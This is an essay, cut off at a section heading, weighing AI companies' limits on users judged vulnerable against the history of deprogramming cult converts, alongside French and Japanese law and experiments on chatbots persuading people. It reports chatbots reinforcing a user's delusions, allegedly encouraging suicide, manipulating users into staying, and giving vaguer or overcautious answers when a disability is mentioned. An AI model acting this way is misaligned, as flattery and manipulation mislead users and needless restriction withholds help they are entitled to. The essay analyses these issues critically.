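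Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, with no significant difference between them. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting crises (9.20, against 8.41 for GPT-4o) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28, against 9.70). In the panic-attack script, it scored two points lower than GPT-4o for safe advice. Keeman and Keeman concluded that users had felt a change in how the models handled danger and mistaken it for a loss of empathy.

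That may be partly right, but the test doesn't refute the protesters. It used the smallest GPT-5 model, not the full-sized models that replaced GPT-4o for paying customers. Every model had instructions to "be warm," and all three scored so close to the top of the scale that it could easily have missed a real difference. A reply can also meet every clinical criterion for empathy and still seem cold to its reader. And the results support the protesters on one point, that the models' behaviour had changed.

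Limits on AI use have a serious argument for not relying entirely on what users say. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of killing himself. A mother's lawsuit alleges that the same model coached her son towards suicide. People who have died cannot campaign against the model, so a count of grateful users like Estrella leaves out the worst outcomes.

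People can also be sincerely mistaken about whether they have checked their beliefs. In The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025), Brooks says he repeatedly asked ChatGPT for "reality checks," but it reinforced the delusion. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, a writer who spent time in hospital recalls that "after sleep and meds, reality reassembled itself." These accounts are good reasons to look for evidence beyond what a user says, but they don't justify treating a user's disagreement as a sign of illness.

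### Does a user's consent show anything?

Xu and colleagues, most of whom work at universities in Shanghai, give the most careful argument for looking behind what users say they want. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A chatbot that seems caring can steer people through its warmth, its framing and the order in which it presents options. Users do not resist, because they do not notice any pressure.
2. Over months, a user hands over one small decision after another, until the chatbot is doing much of her deciding.
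3. She may be entirely satisfied with this, just as someone under a partner's control may state a decision firmly.
4. "Surface consent is therefore not evidence of autonomy."

Richard Delgado argued that converts never had full knowledge and full capacity at the same time, so their agreement to stay in a group was worthless. Xu and colleagues describe users becoming dependent on AI gradually, typically without feeling it happen. Both arguments explain how a contented person might not really have chosen. Delgado's was easier to check, because recruiters revealed who they were on a particular day, while the process Xu and colleagues describe has no such date. Because users typically don't notice their dependence, a user who denies it is saying what the theory predicts.

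They do suggest checking instead whether the user had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could disagree. A transcript can show whether the chatbot offered alternatives and how it reacted to disagreement. It is much harder to tell whether the user's reasons were her own, since most people get many of their reasons from somebody else.

The conclusion goes too far. Xu and colleagues show that consent does not prove autonomy, but agreement is still some evidence of autonomy if people who choose freely are even somewhat more likely to agree than people who don't choose freely. They seem to accept this elsewhere, where they say that a system should take a user's account of her own situation "as evidence rather than as symptom." Taken literally, their instruction that systems "never treat agreement as authorization" would also stop an assistant from sending an email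 that the user had read and approved.

The American free-speech group FIRE starts from the opposite presumption when it argues against regulating adults' conversations with AI: "Adulthood presumes the capacity for judgment, including the freedom to err." The Mental Capacity Act 2005 also presumes capacity but allows evidence to rebut it. A rebuttable presumption seems better than treating consent as conclusive or giving it no weight.

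Xu and colleagues' remedies are much milder than Delgado's, which could end with the appointment of a guardian. Most of Xu and colleagues' remedies restrain the chatbot, much as the injunction in *DL* restrained the son and not his parents. Under these, the chatbot should make alternatives visible, and should not claim that it alone understands the user or punish her for leaving.

### Loneliness, age and diagnosis

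Thomas Robbins objected when critics of religious groups treated converts' loneliness as proof that the groups had overpowered them. If a company made a similar inference about AI and withheld companionship from users who seemed isolated in order to protect them, it could harm those with the most to gain. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially ostracised or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot.

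Users may also get worse help when their query mentions a disability. *AccessEval* (2025) compared language models' answers to neutral queries and to queries that mentioned a disability. Overall quality fell by more than 42% for queries about mobility impairments. A language model acting as judge scored answers about mental and behavioural conditions about 37% lower. Many answers were generic or inaccurate, and some recommended tools for a different disability. The gaps for mental health were smaller on most measures, partly because models made fewer mistakes about accessible devices. The researchers thought training on sensitive topics might also have made the models more cautious.

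*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT assessed two CVs that were identical except that one mentioned disability. ChatGPT often overpraised the candidate whose CV mentioned disability while subtly playing down their experience. In other studies, models rated sentences as more negative or "toxic" just because they contained words related to disability.

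This is fairly good evidence that mentioning a disability can make a model's answers worse, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone tells an assistant about their own illness and then uses it for months. Newer models may also do better than those tested in 2025. The results also don't show that any model judged a user unable to choose. But a wheelchair user who gets a vague answer about travel is worse off whether the cause is a stereotype, excessive caution or a judgment about competence.

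A company could reply that an assistant should not ignore what people disclose. If a man says he has bipolar disorder and wants to work through the night for a week, a good answer will mention that losing sleep can bring on mania. Xu and colleagues offer a sensible rule for such cases: "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do." The man's diagnosis justifies a warning about sleep but not a refusal to help with his project.

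Offering help is also different from overriding a choice, because the user can ignore the offer. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of when language models refer people to professional support, cites mental health first-aid guidelines that recommend gently offering such support even to people who appear not to want it. The study also found that models often still responded to the severity of disclosed symptoms when other parts of the conversation changed how often they made referrals. Referrals based on severity are better targeted than referrals based on a diagnosis.

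### How many flags would be right?

Software that looks for people in crisis will mostly flag people who are not in crisis, unless it makes very few false alarms. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, and 700 of them (0.07%) are in crisis in a given week. OpenAI estimated that the same share of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both rates are assumptions, since OpenAI has not published its own.

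The detector finds 630 of the 700. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, which is 9,993 people. Only 630 of its 10,623 flags are right, or about 6%. If the false-alarm rate is ten times lower, about 39% are right:

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis whom it flags | 630 | 630 |
| People in crisis whom it misses | 70 | 70 |
| Other people whom it flags | 9,993 | 999 |
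| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 39% |

The problem grows if the company runs the detector every week. If false alarms were random, about 41% of users would get at least one in a year at the 1% rate, and about 5% at the 0.1% rate. But they would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a crime novelist or a nurse who asks about overdoses. *Please Reach Out* gives the example of someone who describes persistent sadness to a chatbot that is playing a fantasy character. The person may be serious or may be acting out a story.

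How accurate a detector must be depends on what happens after it flags someone. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags about 16 people for every person it flags correctly. Acting on every flag does more good than harm only if the average benefit to someone in crisis is more than about 16 times the average harm to someone wrongly flagged. At a rate of 0.1%, the benefit needs to be only about 1.6 times the harm.

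A banner with a helpline number easily meets this standard if it helps at all, because a person who doesn't need it loses only a second or two. But even mild measures need some evidence of benefit. In MSUToday (2026), researchers urged caution about laws requiring regular reminders that a chatbot is not human, because little research supports such reminders.

A call to a relative does far more damage when it is a mistake. It might still be justified if the person seems about to die, because saving one life could outweigh 16 humiliating phone calls. It would be very hard to justify for a risky investment. China's measures require providers to contact someone in both situations. Mistakes are easier to defend if the user chose the contact in advance, because the user has accepted the risk of some false alarms. In its *Update on mental health-related work*, OpenAI said it would soon let adults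 choose such a contact.

A correct flag still doesn't show that someone lacks capacity. If half of the 630 could make the decision in question, only about 3% of the flags would be for people who could not, or 19% with the better detector.

### Lists that keep growing

Ted Patrick soon extended his deprogramming to targets outside religion, and Xu and colleagues explain why lists of vulnerable people also tend to grow. A list might begin with minors and older adults, then add people with psychiatric diagnoses, the bereaved, carers, refugees and people who struggle with medical information. Each addition is reasonable, and there is no obvious place to stop.

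The groups also overlap. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for her spouse. If a system applies the strictest rule for any group she belongs to, each misfortune adds a possible reason to restrict her.

OpenAI's descriptions of when ChatGPT changes models may be an example of widening. The company's announcement of 2 September 2025 referred to conversations with certain signs, such as those of acute distress. Wu recounts that on 27 September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said the model could change when a conversation involved "sensitive and emotional topics." Acute distress is rare, but people discuss emotional topics whenever they write a eulogy or complain about a sister. OpenAI may have intended the broader rule from the beginning. Either way, users could not tell from these statements which conversations the rule covered.

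Categories do not always widen. China's regulator dropped its draft ban on simulated relatives for older people. Some widening is justified because early lists miss people. A list of diagnoses would not have included Brooks, who had no history of mental illness.

To deal with this, Xu and colleagues propose that companies look for vulnerable situations instead of vulnerable people. A situation combines the user's condition, the subject, the way the relationship is developing and the design of the product, such as whether it remembers past chats. Someone's age or illness can make a system more alert but does not settle how it should respond. They add four safeguards:

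- the system infers no more about the user than the response requires;
- its assessment expires when the situation changes;
- the user can dispute the assessment, and this affects what happens next;
- any intervention is in proportion to the danger, and preferably reversible.

This approach improves on both conservatorships and lists of vulnerable groups because, like the Mental Capacity Act, it ties a judgment to particular circumstances at a particular time. The 78-year-old could get a careful response when she talks about her late husband and an ordinary answer when she asks about her pension.

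But the list of situations considered vulnerable could grow even faster than the list of vulnerable groups. Xu and colleagues' signs of vulnerability include asking for reassurance and asking a question with a preferred answer in mind, which nearly everybody does. They describe vulnerability to attachment as "close to universal among sustained users." Such a broad definition does little harm if the chatbot responds in a calmer tone, but it would be alarming if users lost access because of it.

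Attachment also creates a problem for the second safeguard. Xu and colleagues say that it shows only across many conversations, so a system has to remember something about the user to detect it, and a lasting record of someone's attachment is much like a label. They acknowledge that current systems cannot reliably do what they propose.

### What companies gain

Families who decided that a convert needed deprogramming paid the deprogrammers. AI companies also have an interest in what they decide about users, but that interest can favor either restricting use or allowing it.

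AI companies gain when people keep talking. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who found that many companion apps responded with emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. Users then sometimes engaged up to 14 times as much as they otherwise would have after saying goodbye. According to the Journal, people at OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users.

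Companies can also gain from restrictions. Shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company over users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Retiring an old model also let OpenAI concentrate on the ones most people used. None of these interests depends on whether a particular user can choose. A company acting on them might overlook a contented subscriber who was slowly giving up his friends, and restrict a novelist whose plot resembled the events in a lawsuit.

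Talking about vulnerable users can also divert attention from the product. *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, a letter to a journal, warns that teaching people to use chatbots wisely can shift responsibility from developers to users. It says the gambling industry did something similar by steering research and policy towards problem gamblers and away from its own practices. In Brooks's case, OpenAI could have acted on the problems Adler found in ChatGPT's messages without assessing Brooks's mental state.

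The best defence of letting companies decide is that nobody else can act in time. A company's software can respond while a suicidal person is still typing, whereas the hearing in *Katz* lasted more than two weeks. Companies are not neutral, but neither were the parents and judges in deprogramming cases. Lawsuits give companies a reason to take danger seriously, and plaintiffs' lawyers claim credit for pushing OpenAI to act.

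But lawsuits mostly punish AI companies for protecting users too little. If a chatbot encourages a suicide, the family can sue for an enormous loss, while someone wrongly treated as suicidal may lose only a conversation or a favourite model, which is rarely worth taking to court. Companies that restrict too many adults therefore don't face the kind of expense that Jason Scott's lawsuit imposed on deprogrammers for wrongful rescue.

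## Where does the comparison fail?

The comparison fails on physical force, which most of the rulings against deprogrammers depended on. Ted Patrick's helpers kept Susan Wirth handcuffed to a bed for two weeks, whereas a person who loses a feature of ChatGPT can still close the laptop, complain to friends and try another company's product. William Eilers won his case because his captors had locked him up, and six people won theirs because their relatives had guarded them in a hotel outside Barcelona. Neither judgment would help someone whose chatbot had become less friendly, because that person has not been confined.

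But a restriction imposed without force can still rest on bad reasoning. Suppose a bank clerk decides that an eighty-year-old customer is confused, and quietly stops mentioning the accounts that pay more interest. He has used no force, but she has a fair complaint if she is able to choose an account. Her loss is much smaller than Wirth's, so weaker evidence could justify withholding the information. The clerk still needs some evidence, and he should get it by talking to her rather than relying on her age.

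A provider's actions can also lead other people to use force. China's measures require a provider to contact a relative or other emergency contact if a user's life is clearly in danger. The provider cannot control what that person does next, and relatives were usually the ones who hired deprogrammers.

### Declining to supply something

Deprogrammers took converts away from groups that wanted to keep them. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped providing its own product when it retired GPT-4o. Similarly, a bookshop that stops selling astrology books does not wrong astrologers, even if the owner considers them foolish.

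This answers the objection when a company drops a product for everybody and customers can go elsewhere. It is a weaker answer if the bookshop sells astrology books to most adults but turns away those who look lonely. The owner is then judging his customers, who can reasonably ask how he knows they can't handle such books.

When the state requires a company to withhold a feature, the company is not really declining to supply it. If the law binds every supplier, the customer cannot get the feature from another one.

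### Punishing the person who applies the pressure

Deprogrammers targeted the believer, whereas many AI rules, such as Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, restrict the company whose product does the influencing. France and Japan have also passed laws that restrict whoever does the influencing, with religious groups in mind.

In 2001, French legislators considered making "mental manipulation" a crime. According to the *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2023) of the Conseil d'Etat, which advises the French government on bills, they could not define it without restricting personal freedom too much. Instead, they extended the existing offence of abuse of weakness, which already protected people such as minors and the seriously ill. It now also covered anyone in a state of "psychological or physical subjection" caused by serious or repeated pressure, or by techniques likely to impair their judgment.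 A prosecutor had to show that the accused had exploited this state. The law did not criminalise the person being exploited or give anyone the power to seize them.

The Journal officiel's *Loi no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024) went further by making it a crime in itself to put or keep someone in subjection if this seriously damages their health or leads them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000, rising to five years and €750,000 if the offender used an online service. Supporters in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, said this filled a gap in the law and would help victims get compensation.

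The Conseil d'Etat objected that the first draft covered far too much. The government then limited its bill to direct pressure on an identified person, which would exclude general statements on social media. But the Act parliament passed omits the word "direct". In *Renforcer la lutte contre les dérives sectaires* (2023), the law committee of the Sénat, the upper house, complained that the new crime duplicated existing ones and could confuse prosecutions for domestic violence.

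Another new offence covers people who use repeated pressure or trickery to make a patient abandon medical treatment, where this is clearly likely to cause very serious harm. The Conseil d'Etat thought that existing crimes dealt with this and that the offence threatened scientific debate. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Dérives sectaires : l'Assemblée vote contre l'instauration d'un délit anti-charlatanisme* reports that the deputy Paul Molac feared for whistleblowers such as Irène Frachon, the doctor who exposed the dangers of the drug Mediator. The final text exempts whistleblowers and cases in which the circumstances show that the patient made a free and informed choice, for instance after getting clear and complete information about the consequences.

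But that second exemption does not apply if the patient was in a state of subjection. A court can set aside her consent even if she knew all the facts and says she chose freely. The Sénat's committee noted that the government had made its changes partly because some victims have difficulty seeing themselves as weak. French judges must therefore decide, as the judges in *Katz* did, how to tell a dominated person from a devoted one.

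Critics think French courts are answering this question badly. In Privas, five former sisters of a traditional Catholic community took part in a case against its leader, who received a six-month suspended sentence. Massimo Introvigne, a sociologist who has long defended new religious movements, reports in *France Famille Missionnaire de Notre-Dame* that the court cleared the leader of four of the five charges. Introvigne considers the French concepts a new name for discredited theories of brainwashing. *FRANCE*, a commentary by the human rights group HRWF, objects that there was no physical coercion or financial exploitation, and says it is unclear whether the court applied the 2001 law or the 2024 one.

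Critics have called the wording of France's 2001 law vague from the start. *Freedom of religion and religious minorities in France* (2002), a resolution of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE), invited France to clarify what the "offence" was and who the "offender" was. France's highest criminal court held in 2016 that the wording was precise enough. The critics are right that "subjection" is close to "brainwashing", but a mistake about it has different consequences in Privas than it had in San Francisco. In Privas, the accused gets a trial before anyone punishes him, and the sisters who stayed are free to go on praying.

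Japan's law relies less on judging anyone's state of mind. AP (2022) reported that it was aimed mainly at the Unification Church's fundraising. The *Act on Preventing Unjust Solicitation of Donations by Corporations* (Japanese Law Translation, 2022) says that organisations asking for donations must take care not to suppress people's free will and must give them enough information to identify the organisation. If an organisation neglects these duties, officials can recommend that it comply and can publicise a refusal, but they cannot punish the neglect itself.

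The stricter rules concern conduct that an outsider can check. Fundraisers may not refuse to leave a donor's home, stop the donor from leaving, or use threats to keep the donor from phoning for advice. They may not ask people to borrow money or sell their home to donate. If an inexperienced person mistakenly believes that a fundraiser returns their affection, the fundraiser may not exploit this by saying that the relationship will end without a donation. If an organisation persists and then defies an official order to stop, the offender faces up to a year in prison or a fine of one million yen.

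For most of these tactics, donors who were misled can cancel their gifts. Their spouses and dependent children can also cancel cash gifts to protect future support payments, even if the donor is still a contented member. This overrides the donor's wishes to protect people who depend on the donor, so it is not paternalism. The spouse or children must also show that the group broke the rules.

JNPOC (2022), a Japanese organisation that supports nonprofits, feared that the proposed law would discourage genuine donations to legitimate charities. That is a real drawback, although the Act requires officials to consider religious and political freedom when applying it. A careful charity can also avoid the banned tactics without assessing each donor's state of mind.

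One test of whether a rule restrains the influencer rather than the person influenced is whether an informed adult can still get what she wants. A Japanese believer can still give her savings to the Unification Church if nobody has trapped or frightened her. But a law that forbade companies to sell AI companions to people who seem dependent would in practice restrain those people, even though it was formally addressed to the companies. The objection from presumed incapacity would then be as strong as if the law restricted them directly.

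### Religion, thought and information

The appeal judges in *Katz* relied partly on religious freedom. Most conversations with an AI assistant have nothing to do with religion, so that argument rarely applies. The First Amendment also restrains American governments, not private companies, so a user cannot rely on it against OpenAI's own rules.

But the judges also found the conservatorship statute too vague to apply to "the world of ideas", and an assistant that discusses politics or medicine also deals in ideas. In Europe, Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought as well as religion, and Article 10 protects expression.

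The Conseil d'Etat criticised the French offence about medical treatment, pointing out that the European Court of Human Rights protects the freedom to accept or refuse a particular treatment, provided there is no improper pressure. A man who asks a chatbot whether to continue chemotherapy is preparing to use that freedom, even though he is not practising a religion. Religion's special status therefore weakens the legal case against limits on AI but does not defeat it. The moral case never depended on religion, since Wirth's campaign against the death penalty was political.

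### Better evidence, and a law that already applies

The parents in *Katz* had no record of what recruiters had said to their children. Chatbots leave a record of their conversations, so Steven Adler could read what ChatGPT had told Allan Brooks instead of relying on Brooks's memory.

A chat log is much better evidence about the chatbot than about the user. It does not show whether he slept, whether he repeated the theory to his wife or laughed about it with her, or whether he was drafting a novel. Logs are therefore more useful to a regulator trying to prove that a product flattered people into false beliefs than to a company trying to judge whether one customer can make a decision.

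Some AI users have an illness that doctors already recognise. Barbara Underwood had no standard diagnosis, even according to her parents' psychiatrist, but a psychiatrist who read much of Brooks's chat thought he appeared manic and psychotic. Doctors can recognise psychosis without a special theory of AI influence, and someone who is psychotic may really be unable to choose.

Emergency psychiatric law already covers the most dangerous cases. In California, police officers and authorised clinicians can have a person held for up to 72 hours if a mental disorder makes them a danger to themselves or others, or gravely disabled. A hospital that wants to keep the person for up to 14 more days must justify it, normally at a hearing within four days. In England, detention for assessment usually requires two doctors' recommendations and lasts at most 28 days, and the patient can challenge it before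 a tribunal. California's code also forbids presuming a person incompetent because they have had psychiatric treatment, even involuntary treatment.

These laws weaken the case for letting companies decide which adults are able to choose for themselves. If a user seems psychotic, the assistant can explain how to get help, and clinicians who can meet him can decide whether to override his wishes.

A man can be spending his savings on an imaginary invention and still not be ill enough for anyone to detain him legally. Eilers's family met the same obstacle. The inventor's family can still argue with him, as Eilers's family could with Eilers, but because the threshold for detention is high, some people will ruin themselves before anyone is allowed to stop them.

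### Where limits on AI look worse

Patrick claimed about 2,000 clients by 1980, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. A new rule that wrongly restricted one in every 1,000 of those users would affect more than 800,000 people, about 400 times Patrick's claimed total. Each would lose far less than a captive did. However, a company's badly chosen software setting repeats the same mistake for every similar user, whereas deprogrammers made their mistakes one household at a time.

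Users may also never find out that they have been restricted. Susan Peterson knew what her father had done and could go to the police. Someone whose assistant has become vague about medication may assume that it can't give a better answer, and she can't dispute a judgment she doesn't know about. Companies could fix this by telling her, so the secrecy is a fault in how they apply limits rather than in limits themselves.

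The last disadvantage is harder to remove. People use assistants to make decisions, so a limit meant to protect someone with poor judgment may take away a tool that improves it. A rule that kept people with delusions away from AI would have cut Brooks off from Gemini, which helped him break free of his delusions. Deprogrammers did something similar when they isolated converts from friends who might have advised them.

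### An assistant that tries to change your mind

The closest thing to deprogramming would be an assistant that tries to argue a user out of a belief. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI they had built for this purpose reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory each had named, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

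In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why arguing with an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories. They ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue against it. In the second experiment, their average confidence fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. Of those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% finished on the "false" side.

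In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| What the AI did | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Argued with evidence, as in the original study | 10.9 points |
| The same, after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Informed participants without trying to persuade them | 11.6 points |
| Tried to persuade them without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

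Only the last version, in which the AI argued without facts, did clearly worse than the original. The AI instead used stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims. Deprogrammers made a similar appeal when they brought in distressed relatives. The experiment could detect only large differences, so hiding the AI's purpose might still help a little, but the method plainly works without secrecy.

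It also works without pressure to recant. Participants could finish the study whatever they believed at the end, whereas a convert often had to renounce the group to leave the room, so a participant's change of mind is much better evidence of persuasion. The result also counts against treating a strange belief as a sign that someone cannot reason, because many firm believers responded to reasons. Keeping the belief did not show incapacity either, since some of those who kept it distrusted the AI or thought its evidence was thin. The method might still fail with a user like Brooks, because the volunteers were not selected for delusions and may not have included the most committed believers.

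Later experiments mostly support the finding. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. But *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a separate team's study of beliefs about Covid-19, found that confidence in those beliefs fell by 7 points when participants knew they were arguing with an AI, and by about 13 when they believed it was a person. Participants also found the openly labelled AI less neutral and more threatening to their freedom. If these results hold elsewhere, a company that wanted to change people's minds would be tempted to disguise its chatbot, much as recruiters had concealed the name of the Unification Church.

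An AI can also lower belief in a conspiracy theory when it has little evidence to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The AI urged caution and asked open questions more than usual, and belief still fell by about 7 points more than in a conversation about something else. Caution was good advice, but early suspicions sometimes turn out to be correct, so an AI's success in weakening a belief does not show that the belief was false.

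The same technique can spread falsehoods. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. When a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points, and when it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1. The ordinary version gave similar results. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments more highly, and came to trust AI more, than did those who heard the case against it. Their approval, like the gratitude of deprogrammed converts, is therefore poor evidence that the persuasion was good for them.

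Safeguards made a large difference. Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief in conspiracy theories to 4.6 points and left its debunking about as effective. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Users still have to trust whoever writes the instructions. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who came to see an AI as politically biased were less persuaded by it and less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

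Mill thought we may reason with people about choices that harm only themselves, but may not force them. By that standard, an assistant may disagree with a user who brings up a conspiracy theory, and many assistants should do so more often because they tend to be sycophantic. An assistant would come closer to deprogramming if it concealed its purpose, kept returning to the subject after the user asked it to stop, or refused unrelated help, such as explaining her lease, until she gave up the theory. If she has heard the evidence and still believes the theory, the assistant can drop the subject, whereas a deprogrammer would have kept going.

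## How can people be protected without being presumed incapable?

The American deprogrammers who turned to exit counselling gave up force but mostly kept their belief in mind control. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* gives several reasons for the change besides the risk of prosecution and lawsuits. Some people in the field had trained as psychologists or social workers and could have lost their professional standing. Others had noticed that gentler methods often worked just as well and did less damage to the family when they failed. Joseph Szimhart, who co-wrote the article, worked on more than 300 cases and estimates that perhaps a tenth or fewer involved force. He gave up forcible cases in 1991, partly because he had faced criminal charges over a failed one in Idaho. A jury later acquitted him.

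Exit counselling usually has five steps:

1. A worried relative contacts a counsellor, who asks how the member has changed since joining. If nothing suggests that the group is harming them, the counselling stops there.
2. The counsellor teaches the family about the group, often for two days or more.
3. The family asks the member to meet the counsellor, who often brings a former member of the same group.
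4. If the member agrees, they spend up to three or four days discussing the group's history, leader and methods. The member can stop at any point.
5. The member decides whether to leave, and the counsellors accept the decision.

Sylvia Buford's scheme for deprogramming had only one acceptable ending, whereas this one has two.

Some meetings start less honestly. A family may tell the member about the meeting only shortly before the counsellor arrives. In a covert version, the counsellor pretends to meet the member by chance at a social event, makes friends and steers the conversation towards the group. The recruiters who approached David Molko at a San Francisco bus stop did much the same. The member can still walk away, but does not know the purpose of the conversation. Richard Delgado criticised recruiters for keeping people uninformed in this way.

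Counsellors typically charged $500 to $750 a day in 2002, though two evangelical critics had reported ten years earlier that bills over $20,000 a case were not unusual. Several prominent counsellors adopted a code of ethics that bars them from working with anyone who unlawfully restrains a member.

By 2002, nobody had systematically studied the results of exit counselling. Counsellors kept their methods private because they feared that groups would prepare members to resist them. The only first-hand account of a whole case was a book by an Australian couple. The wife had changed her name, left her family and moved more than 2,000 miles to follow a group called Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission. She stopped following it after her husband hired Szimhart and a colleague. One success shows little about how well the method usually works. Even a high success rate would be hard to interpret, because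 people who agree to talk may already have doubts. The main argument for exit counselling is that it does little harm when the family is wrong about the group.

### Court-ordered family meetings

Exit counselling cannot help parents if their daughter refuses to see them or her group keeps them away. In 2017 an Arizona law student proposed that courts order members in these cases to meet their families. The family would first have to persuade a judge that the member was at risk of serious harm. They would meet in a public place, perhaps a restaurant where the family used to celebrate birthdays, for two hours a week over four weeks.

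The parents would come to the first meeting, other relatives and friends to the second, and a former member of a group to the third. At the fourth, a professional counsellor or deprogrammer would press the member to choose between the group and the family. Police could fetch a member who did not turn up. If the member still wanted to stay, the family could get a conservatorship only by proving incapacity beyond reasonable doubt.

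Eight hours in a restaurant is a much smaller imposition than two weeks in handcuffs, and the member goes home after each meeting. But the judge would order the meetings at a hearing without the member. A family with little evidence about the member could rely heavily on the group's reputation, which doesn't show whether the member can choose. After two weeks the member could ask the judge to stop the meetings, but would have to prove that they were able-minded and well informed, whereas the Mental Capacity Act puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a person lacks capacity.

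The fourth meeting is also difficult to justify. If its purpose is to make sure that the member has heard the case against the group, the earlier meetings already do that, and an ultimatum only adds pressure. A court could instead follow *DL* and order the group to let the family visit or deliver a letter. The member could then decide whether to see them.

### Peer support for AI-associated delusions

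Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project in 2025, after a relative who believed ChatGPT was sentient spent three weeks in hospital. Its support for people with AI-associated delusions resembles exit counselling, except that they usually seek it out themselves. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, the project has about 400 members and holds four online meetings a week. Members also staff a chat server day and night, so that someone tempted to go back to a chatbot can talk to a person.

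Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* describes how the group learned to protect its members. At first, people in the middle of a delusion joined and posted long messages, many written by AI. Moderators now meet applicants by video before admitting them. Relatives have their own channels, because recovering people often want to talk through their delusions, which can distress someone whose marriage has just ended over one. Some members relapse and leave, and the moderators tell them they can return.

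The group has had the most success with people who had already begun to doubt. Allan Brooks, who helps run it, told Harrison Dupré that for every email from someone seeking a way out, he gets another from someone insisting that he had been right all along. A moderator who calls himself Dex joined hoping to find a way to reach his wife, who believed she was talking to spirits through ChatGPT. He never found one, and they are divorcing.

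Support group members give fairly consistent accounts of what helped them. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), a man called James recalls spending $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. Then he read a newspaper article about Brooks and recognised himself within a few paragraphs. In the group, he valued disagreement and replies that did not come at once. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, began to doubt after seeing Brooks on television. Journalists had made this information available to everyone, so nobody had to establish that either man was ill before he could receive it.

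Supporters in the group also use LEAP, which stands for listen, empathise, agree and partner. The psychologist Xavier Amador, whose brother has schizophrenia, told The Carlat Report that he developed it with the psychiatrist Aaron Beck for reaching people who do not understand that they are seriously ill. Suppose a man believes that ChatGPT has chosen him to save the world, and he has not slept for three nights. His sister can use LEAP without accepting the mission or arguing about it:

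1. She listens to his account without judging it.
2. She tells him that so much responsibility must be exhausting.
3. She finds something they agree on, such as that he needs a clear head.
4. She offers to help him get some sleep, or to go with him to a doctor about it.

If the sister is wrong about her brother's judgment, he has lost only an evening. Mental health experts gave similar advice in 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'*, calling careful compassion the hardest and most essential part of helping.

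There is very little evidence that any of this works. *Family psychoeducation to support patients with psychotic illness* (Tsisar, Zentner and colleagues, 2026) tested a nine-week course that included LEAP on 13 carers of young adults with psychosis. The study had no control group, and the carers' overall burden did not change significantly over two years. It did not measure whether the patients recovered, and the course did not concern AI.

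*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) draws on 185 reports that people sent to the Human Line Project. Only eight mentioned recovery, while 30 described continuing symptoms. Most reports mentioned neither, and people wrote in to report harm, so these figures don't show a recovery rate of 4%. They also don't support the hope that most people recover once they find the group. Brisson co-wrote the analysis, and his Human Line Project also works with lawyers suing OpenAI, so the project has a stake in how serious the harm looks.

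Evidence from related problems is slightly more encouraging. Sears (2026), in *It Was Like a Little Family*, reports a British study in which online peer groups helped people who hear voices feel less isolated. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people who felt addicted to chatbots. Of 28 posts about cutting down or quitting, 13 called it helpful and 15 did not. Among people absorbed in role-play, 18 of 19 posts about hobbies or other outlets, such as writing stories, called them helpful. These people had compulsions rather than delusions, and they chose to post. But if quitting often doesn't help people who want to quit, a company should not assume that cutting off someone who wants to continue will cure them.

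### Supporting a decision or replacing it

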